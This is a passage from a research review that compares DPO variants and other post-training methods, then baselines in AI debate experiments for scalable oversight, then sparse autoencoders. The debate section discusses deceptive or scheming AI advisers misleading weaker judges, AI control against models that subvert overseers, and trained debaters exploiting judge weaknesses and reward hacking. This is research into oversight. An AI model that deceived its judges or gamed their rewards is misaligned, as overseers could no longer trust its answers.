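By 2026, DPO had dozens of variants, most of them introduced in papers that reported an improvement over the original. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO, including the original, by using each to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with the same code and data. Li ran each version five times with different random seeds and measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

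None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%. SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse than DPO.

"Not significantly better" is a weaker result here than it sounds. Because Li made 19 comparisons with DPO, he reasonably lowered the threshold for significance from the usual p < 0.05 to p < 0.0026, but with only five runs per method, this left little chance of detecting a moderate improvement. Li states that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which can't be right, since ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. Based on the variation between runs, a variant would have needed a true lead of roughly seven points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

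The runs also may not have been fully independent. Li reports that 12 of the 20 versions ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, which shouldn't happen if the seeds changed the training.

The study is good evidence that most variants bring no large gain over DPO on this task, though it doesn't rule out small gains. Its results don't fit Li's own estimate that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about one percentage point, since the best and worst of the 20 were almost 16 points apart.

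### SimPO's move from last place to first

Li's most striking result came from repeating a smaller comparison on larger models. SimPO does without a reference model. It scores a reply by the average log-probability of its word-pieces, and it tries to make the preferred reply beat the rejected one by a set margin. It was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion:

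| Method | 1.5B, strict marking | 7B, strict marking | 7B, flexible marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% | not reported |

Li concluded that the ranking depends on model size. That may be true, but several other features of the experiment could have produced the same pattern.

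#### The same settings for every method

All the methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and all the preference methods used β = 0.1. That β is normal for DPO but not for SimPO, whose developers used 2.0 or 2.5 and relayed advice that 10 might be even better. Li writes that the 20 variants used their published default settings, but the β listed for SimPO is 0.1.

DPO and SimPO use β on different scales. DPO multiplies β by a log-probability summed over the whole reply, while SimPO multiplies it by the average log-probability per token. If the preferred and rejected replies are each 100 tokens long, a β of 0.1 in DPO corresponds roughly to a β of 10 in SimPO.

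SimPO's loss for a pair of replies is

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta m-\gamma)$$

where m is the gap between their average log-probabilities and γ sets the margin. Differentiating it shows that training pushes the replies apart with a force of βσ(γ − βm), which falls to half its maximum when m reaches γ/β. In the models that SimPO's developers released, γ/β was between 0.12 and 0.8. The push had therefore weakened to half by the time the word-pieces of the preferred reply were on average 1.1 to 2.2 times as probable as those of the rejected one. Li set γ to 0.5, so γ/β was 5, and the push reached half strength only when they were about 148 times as probable.

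At these settings, SimPO keeps updating the model at nearly full strength long after the model has learned the preference. This might have damaged the smaller models, which would fit the result at 3 billion parameters, where SimPO lowered the score from 10.7% to 6.9%. It doesn't explain why the same settings worked well at 7 billion. Only a rerun with SimPO's recommended values could show how much of the change came from model size.

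Even methods closer to DPO respond differently to the same β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β multiplies the gradient in DPO and most of its variants, so lowering β also slows learning. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the preference margin is β/2 in DPO but 1/β in IPO, so halving β halves the gradient in DPO and doubles it in IPO.

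In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and a fixed learning rate, Kruzhilov found that lowering β let the model move further from the reference model, as textbooks say, but only up to a point. The KL divergence rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the lowest values of β the model hardly moved. These runs used a simple optimiser, whereas Li used AdamW, which adjusts for the size of the gradient and hides much of the effect unless β is very small. The effect therefore probably matters less for Li's results than SimPO's margin does.

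#### How the answers were marked

Strict marking accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible marking looks for a number elsewhere in the reply. At 3 billion parameters, whether DPO helped depended on the marking. DPO raised the strict score from 10.7% to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score from 62.9% to 42.9%. Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect, and SimPO lowered both scores.

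At 7 billion parameters, SimPO falls from first to fourth of five under flexible marking, and DPO takes first place. But flexible marking must have wrongly rejected at least 4.9% of SimPO's replies, perhaps by picking up a different number, because a reply that passes strict marking contains the right answer in the right place. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO has 85.8% and DPO 85.0%, effectively a tie, and SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.5.

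#### Single runs

The 7-billion-parameter results look very precise because runs with different seeds gave identical scores. Li found that the code never passed the seed to the part that shuffles the data, so the repeated runs were copies of one another. Li fixed the bug and reran the methods at 1.5 billion parameters, where SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. At 3 billion, two runs of DPO scored 16.5% and 12.4%. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion is based on effectively one run of each, so a rerun could easily reverse it.

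#### Partial training at the largest size

To save memory, Li trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. Li also compared the two methods at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but the check is not very informative because it used strict marking, which mostly measured formatting at that size. LoRA might have protected the larger model from SimPO's unusual settings.

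#### Mathematics instead of preferences

Li's training data consisted of solutions to GSM8K problems, and nobody judged whether the replies were helpful or safe. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's own solutions, while the preference methods learned from the model's attempts, so comparing their results is partly a comparison of the training data.

The order changed again on MATH, a set of harder problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained on easy problems with five methods, scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, and SimPO came second. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so this order is probably noise.

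The reversal is limited to small models with these settings, where SimPO did clearly worse than DPO. On a larger model, the two did about equally well. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) provides independent evidence that a model's size can affect such comparisons. It compared pairwise methods, which only require the preferred reply to score higher than the rejected one, with pointwise methods, which push each reply's score up or down separately. The two kinds did about equally well when the task was very easy or very hard for the model. Pairwise methods did better in between, for example when models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned from a broad set of chat preferences. The same task is easier for a larger model, so using one can widen or close the gap between two methods.

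### SimPO and DPO with a new judge

SimPO's reputation rests on chat benchmarks, where *SimPO* (2024) reported leads over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Its developers also released their trained models, so other people could test the same models again. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, did this with GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

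| Starting model | SimPO, 2024 | DPO, 2024 | SimPO, 2026 | DPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 44.7% | 40.3% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 22.0% | 18.2% | 6.8% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B base | 21.4% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 5.1% |

SimPO kept its lead on one of the three models. Its original advantage on the other two has gone, but the new gaps are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that DPO is better. Pang and colleagues were promoting their own method and had no obvious reason to favour DPO over SimPO. But they generated new replies, so the judge may not be the only thing that changed.

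They also trained both methods on a different set of 7,000 preference pairs. SimPO scored 7.1% to DPO's 2.9% with length control, but DPO scored 12.2% to SimPO's 5.8% without it.

Papers on new variants still often claim to beat older methods by much less than this. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) calls its method a new state of the art because it beat DPO by 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate and SimPO by 0.66 points on the length-controlled win rate. With 805 prompts, a win rate of around 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The method's 2.6-point lead over SimPO on Arena-Hard is larger but comes from the same kind of test.

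### How far all the methods are from the best possible reward

All of these studies compare the methods with one another. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) instead compares them with the highest average reward possible at a given KL divergence. The best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, so researchers can estimate its average reward by drawing replies from the reference model and weighting them, without training the policy itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 replies per prompt, though about 1,000 were usually enough.

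The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model for summarization and a 7-billion-parameter model for safety. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well below the known limit at every KL level, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit throughout.

The comparison is less fair to DPO than to the others, because DPO was trained on preference pairs, without the reward model that scored it. At high KL, best-of-n also agrees with the limit partly because of how the limit is estimated. An estimate based on 10,000 replies can't exceed the score of the best one, which is the reply that best-of-10,000 returns. Drawing 10,000 replies to each question takes far too much compute for real use. The limit's value as a standard also depends on how good the reward model is.

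### What holds across the studies

The best-supported finding is that methods which learn from the model's own fresh replies usually beat methods which learn from a fixed set of pairs. Xu and colleagues saw this with iterative DPO on dialogue and safety, and the same pattern would help explain why online DPO did well in the study by Spangher and colleagues. In Li's comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. *ProMedical* (2026) found the same order on a test of medical replies, where GRPO scored 76.4%, PPO 74.2% and DPO on fixed pairs 72.1%.

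There are exceptions. Iterative DPO did worse on programming problems than supervised fine-tuning alone. At 0.5 billion parameters, Li's version of GRPO scored slightly below DPO and took 46 times as long to train, probably because such a small model rarely produces a correct solution to learn from. Online methods also need a way to score fresh replies. In mathematics and programming, a program can reliably check whether each answer is right, but a developer training a model to be honest or harmless would not have such reliable feedback.

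More than one study also found that data matters. Ivison and colleagues gained far more from better preference pairs than from changing the algorithm, and Xu and colleagues raised DPO's safety rate by 24 points just by removing uninformative pairs.

It is less clear which online method is best. GRPO beat PPO by a wide margin on summaries in the study by Spangher and colleagues, but by only two points in *ProMedical*. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to be helpful and found rewards of 0.236 for GRPO and 0.211 for PPO, a difference within the margin of error. GRPO had moved much further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.78 against 0.43, so PPO might have earned the higher reward at the same KL.

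Whether DPO or PPO ranked higher has depended on how well researchers tuned PPO and whether they trained DPO on fresh replies. PPO did better in the two 2024 studies that compared them most closely, but its advantage on ordinary chat was modest. SimPO's rank has changed with the judge, the data, the scoring method and the model's size, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time using SimPO's recommended settings. Studies have not established a reliable order among the other DPO variants.

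The largest model trained in these comparisons had 34 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. If a method's rank can change between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, results at these sizes are weak evidence about which method would work best on a much larger model.

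## Baselines in experiments on debate

When no program can check a model's answers, developers often have to rely on a judge who knows less than the model. Debate is one proposal for helping that judge. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei put forward in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less able judge (a person or a weaker model) decides which is right. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a model trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

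Researchers usually test debate by measuring how often judges pick the right answer with and without it. They have disagreed about what judges should get instead of a debate, and that choice can make debate look very good or nearly useless.

### The baselines and what they measure

Experiments on debate have used four main baselines:

- **Direct answering.** The judge answers alone. If the debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't, researchers sometimes also test a judge who has read it.
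- **Consultancy.** A single AI adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. The researchers choose the side, and they make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.
- **Open consultancy.** The adviser chooses which answer to defend.
- **Double consultancy.** Two advisers defend opposite answers and the judge reads both, but neither adviser sees what the other wrote.

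*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. But chatbots normally choose their own answers, so open consultancy is the closer match.

The difference between ordinary and open consultancy has a large effect on scores. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The adviser defends the right one with probability a, and the judge accepts the adviser's answer with probability c if it is right and w if it is wrong. A judge who rejects it picks the other answer, so

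$$\text{accuracy}=a\,c+(1-a)(1-w)$$

A judge who accepts everything has c = w = 1, so the judge's accuracy is simply a. In ordinary consultancy that is 50%, however good the adviser is. In open consultancy it is the adviser's own accuracy. For example, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used an adviser that chose the right answer to 88% of questions about a text. With that adviser, three imaginary judges would get these scores:

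| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Ordinary consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 100% | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| Fairly trusting | 90% | 60% | 65% | 84% |
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 80% | 88% |

If the trusting judge scored 75% after debates, researchers could report that this was 25 points higher than with consultancy or 13 points lower than with open consultancy.

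The trusting judge and the discerning judge get the same score in open consultancy, even though the trusting judge never catches an error. Their scores differ by 30 points in ordinary consultancy, but only because the adviser is wrong far more often than it would be if it chose which answer to defend. The calculation also assumes that judges behave the same way in both settings, but a judge who knew that the adviser was usually right would probably trust it more.

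### The dispute over open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that researchers should replace ordinary consultancy with open consultancy. In his version, developers train the adviser to pick a side and argue for it. The judge estimates how likely that side is to be right, and the adviser receives this estimate as its reward. After training, people ask the adviser to pick a side and take its choice as the final answer.

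This seems risky if the adviser might be deceptive. Roger replied that training pushes the adviser towards whichever side it can defend more convincingly. If the best argument for the truth is more convincing than the best one for the falsehood, even an adviser with bad intentions will learn to defend the truth. If the falsehood is at least as convincing, the adviser may defend it every time, but ordinary consultancy would do no better than chance on such a question.

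He also gave examples in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose true arguments are only slightly more convincing on average, and the judge's impression of each argument varies a lot for reasons nobody can predict. If true arguments average 0.1 and false ones −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1, a judge who compares the two sides of a debate will be right only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, the adviser can't predict the variation, so it earns the most reward by defending the truth every time. The adviser can also work through a long calculation before choosing a side, which is of little use to a debater whose side is already fixed.

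Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy with a trained adviser would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY, a reading test that many debate experiments use. He concluded that anyone who proposes a form of debate should check that it improves on open consultancy, which is simpler.

Akbir Khan, who led one of the main debate experiments, objected in a comment on Roger's post that the persuasiveness of an argument depends on the setting. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument alone but would have to choose between them after seeing both. Roger's example assumes that two arguments are as convincing side by side as they are separately. Khan also saw no reason to assume that the truth is more convincing than a falsehood when nobody challenges the falsehood. Where it isn't,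 a scheming adviser that can choose its side will take every opportunity to mislead the judge. He still thought open consultancy was the better baseline for research on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers.

Another researcher behind the debate experiments replied that ordinary consultancy was meant for measuring how much a judge learns from each method, not for practical use. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always deferring to it, which makes differences between oversight methods hard to detect. On this view, open consultancy is fairly compared with open debate, in which the model also chooses its answer.

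*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave another reason for the even split. If human raters can't tell true answers from false ones, RLHF may teach a model to sound truthful without being truthful. Telling an adviser to defend wrong answers shows how judges would cope with such a model. The paper called this setup a worst-case variant of RLHF.

Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, but argued that people asking how to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative. This seems right. Beating ordinary consultancy is evidence that debate helps judges resist a deceptive adviser, but it isn't enough to show that developers should choose debate.

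### The early experiments

#### Human debaters

Michael and colleagues used difficult QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers did not test direct answering separately, but the judges' initial estimates were almost always close to 50%, so both methods clearly beat guessing.

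When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy did equally well. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deception or argument for the difference between the two formats to matter. The consultant had hidden the relevant evidence in 52% of the errors in human consultancies, and the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the errors in debates. With more skill, consultants would presumably hide evidence better and honest debaters would miss less.

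#### AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found an advantage with AI debaters too. They also used QuALITY, and had GPT-4 Turbo generate 16 versions of each argument and present the most persuasive one.

| Method | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
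| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Direct answering, with the story | 92.5% | about 89% or more (estimated) |

These results are also relevant to the dispute between Roger and Khan. In ordinary consultancy, the formula above gives c − w = 2 × accuracy − 1, so any accuracy above 50% means that judges accept true answers more often than false ones. The gap was 8 percentage points for the AI judge and 56 for the human judges, so true answers were more convincing on average even when nobody challenged the false ones.

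That supports Roger's premise only on average, so a deceptive adviser could still lie on the questions where the premise fails. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive consultants made the AI judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate.

Both experiments hid the story from the judge, so debate may have beaten a single adviser partly because two opponents quote more of the relevant evidence. Quoting more evidence wouldn't help a judge who already has all of it and can't follow it.

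#### Nine tasks and a corrected result

Kenton and colleagues tested debate more widely, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and adviser, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three tasks the judge couldn't see the source text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, no information was hidden from the judge.

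Debate beat ordinary consultancy across the tasks. Kenton and colleagues warned that this was probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable:

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.04) |
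| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

When judges could read the hidden text themselves, they did better than with any form of debate or consultancy.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, and had to correct the result. Roger noticed that the weaker judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. His comment led the team to find a bug. They had used the judge's answer instead of the consultant's to work out which side the consultant would have chosen. According to an edit of 11 July 2024 to their blog post of the same title, the main change was an increase in accuracy under open consultancy. After the correction, open consultancy beat open debate on the tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the two were roughly equal for the strongest judge, and open consultancy was ahead for weaker ones.

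Open debate's one clear advantage was that judges were much more likely to notice when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer than they were after open consultancy, though they were also somewhat more likely to reject a right answer. If developers use the judge's verdicts as rewards, a judge who accepts wrong answers teaches the model to repeat its mistakes, so open consultancy's higher overall accuracy could be misleading.

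This was not a full test of Roger's proposal, because nobody had trained the adviser to be convincing. Roger wrote that he most wanted to see an experiment that included this training and then checked whether the adviser still defended what it believed.

### How much comes from hearing both sides

In a debate, the judge sees arguments for both answers, and each debater can attack the other's case. Double consultancy gives the judge both arguments without the attacks. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) introduced it as a stronger baseline in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and found that it closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Much of debate's apparent advantage on QuALITY therefore seems to come from the judge hearing both sides.

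Arnesen and colleagues first had to correct their judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. In ordinary consultancy, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that agrees this often can't score more than 78%, because even if it accepts every right answer, it must also accept 44% of the wrong ones. They trained the judge on human verdicts so that it would agree with the consultant less often, which would make consultancy a stronger baseline for debate.

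They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates with a modified form of DPO. This raised the judge's accuracy by four points. Training a model to win consultancies brought no such improvement, even when they tested it in double consultancy. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training than in a single test.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried something similar to double consultancy with 192 people. The participants knew that the model, a version of GPT-4, was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. They were no more accurate overall than the others, but they did better on questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues conclude that oversight methods should have to beat simply accepting the model's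 answers.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

#### COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o argued from reference sources in 448 debate sessions and 448 ordinary consultancy sessions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The difference among sceptics was under 5 points and not statistically significant.

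In the published breakdown, judges accepted the consultant's position in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. At those rates, judges would have been as accurate as they were with debate if the consultant had been right 70% of the time, and 79% accurate if it had been right 90% of the time. These estimates are only a rough guide to open consultancy, where the adviser chooses its own side, because such an adviser tends to be wrong on the harder questions. But they suggest that debate's ten-point lead depends on the baseline and could disappear with a fairly ordinary adviser.

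#### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) used open consultancy as its main baseline, in which one model proposed a solution and argued for it. The debate condition added a critic, played by the same model, which said whether it agreed with the solution, so neither role required the model to defend a position it considered false. In both conditions, a weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

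The experiments used macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, to avoid rewarding blind trust. In the earlier table, the trusting and discerning judges both had 88% accuracy in open consultancy, but the trusting judge's macro-F1 would be 0.47 and the discerning judge's would be 0.75.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
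|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected few additional correct ones. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first response. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough when the aim is only to check an answer.

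Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability could explain some of the pattern.

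#### People and weaker models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges had no hidden text to rely on. Each person gave an answer, read a debate or consultancy, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with ordinary consultancy.

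The improvement is encouraging, but the comparison with consultancy is less clear than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, and random guessing alone would have raised its accuracy from 41% to 50%. The percentages suggest groups of 92 and 80 people. If so, the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a standard error of nearly eight points, and chance could easily explain it.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models were far more accurate than the human judges to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Still, the study's title is too broad, since debate helped at least one of the weaker models.

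Stronger judges don't always benefit more from an alternative to debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of models, this method did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for the two stronger ones.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

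Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argued that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagined a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score very well despite providing no oversight.

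Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the model argues for that instead. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and the model gains nothing by arguing for the true answer rather than the false one.

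For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the formula that avoids infinite scores. It simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), so it runs from −2 to 2. GPT-4o mini judged answers to 100 school mathematics problems:

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Direct answering | 1.24 | 81% |
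| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

The last column can be calculated from the scores if the model defends each side equally often. The average probability given to the right answer is then (ASD + 2)/4 for both consultancy and debate, so this version of the measure ranks the protocols exactly as that average would. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues criticised earlier experiments for measuring consultancy with an even split, but their own measure has a similar split built in. The main advantage of their measure is that it makes clear that the purpose of the even split is to test whether a model scores higher when it is honest.

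Debate only slightly outperformed direct answering here, and most of its lead over consultancy came from consultancy's poor performance. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues blamed the judge's conversation with the consultant, which they thought made the judge easier to manipulate. The prompts may also have contributed. The consultants' sole goal under their instructions was to convince the judge, regardless of whether their arguments were correct, while the models that gave a single argument had different instructions.

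The measure assumes that current models can imitate both honest and dishonest advisers reasonably well when told to, though developers have trained most of them to be truthful. Researchers also need to know the right answers, so they can't use it on the questions for which oversight matters most. Because the measure is an average, it can be high when honesty is the better strategy on nine questions in ten, even though a model that can identify the tenth still has an incentive to lie on it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

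### Which conclusions survive a change of baseline

Whether debate makes judges more accurate depends on the baseline. Judges are usually more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy, but not consistently more accurate than when they answer directly with nothing hidden from them. On some tasks, they are no more accurate with debate than with open consultancy. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, simply deferring to Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answers would have been more accurate than having the same model judge debates, on both the hidden-text tasks and the other text-only tasks.

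The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that judges are less likely to accept a wrong answer if a capable opponent argues against it than if they hear only the case for it. Experiments with ordinary and open consultancy both support this, and a judge who simply defers catches no wrong answers. In most of the exceptions, the opponent was too weak to help. However, debate has only a small advantage over double consultancy, so the judge may mainly need an argument for the other side, whether or not it responds to the first one.

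Most of these experiments tested models not trained to debate, so they can't show what such training would do. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train models to debate. One found that debate reduced reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, the judge became more accurate on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

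## Sparse autoencoders compared with simple methods

A judge in a debate sees only what the models write. Other researchers have tried to give overseers information from inside the model, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been one of their most popular tools. Early work mostly evaluated SAEs with indirect measures, and few studies compared them with well-tuned simple methods. When researchers began making these comparisons on a large scale in 2025, many of the apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared.

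### What a sparse autoencoder does

At every layer, a language model represents each word-piece as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because each one typically responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simple network that rewrites the list as a few active "features" from a much larger set, for example 160 out of 73,728.

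The SAE's encoder works out how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder stores a direction for each feature, which is another list of 2,304 numbers. If feature j has strength $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, the reconstruction of the activations x is (leaving out a constant)

$$\hat{x}=\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and either penalises or caps the number of active features. Researchers then have a language model look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common.

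Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and used it to make a chatbot that always brought up the bridge (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*). Overseers would like to do the same with more important concepts. If a model had a feature for deception, they could turn it down, or check whether it was active even when the answer looked honest.

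Nobody has a list of the features a model really uses, because developers don't write them in and very different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations. One SAE might have a single feature for living rooms, while another has separate features for the English and French phrases. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. The features still span similar spaces, according to work cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), so these SAEs may be dividing up much the same information in different ways.

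Without such a list, researchers have relied on two kinds of baseline. Comparing an SAE with a strong simple method, such as a prompt, tests whether the SAE is useful for a task. Comparing it with a partly randomised SAE tests whether its score depends on what it has learned. An SAE could easily beat the randomised version and still be less useful than a prompt.

### AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations as it generates text so that its answers include a chosen concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. To steer with an SAE, they added the matching feature's direction to the activations.

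They also tried several simpler methods. Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the result to the model's activations as it writes. For prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction to include the concept. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on 72 example answers per concept, using either LoRA, the partial training method that Li used on his largest model, or a related method called LoReFT.

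A language model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for relevance to the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the same scoring in a later study, *Steering LLMs?*. When they steered a model towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. A model steered towards China was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. It described Beijing, and its answer scored zero.

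Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text. They used AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
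| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

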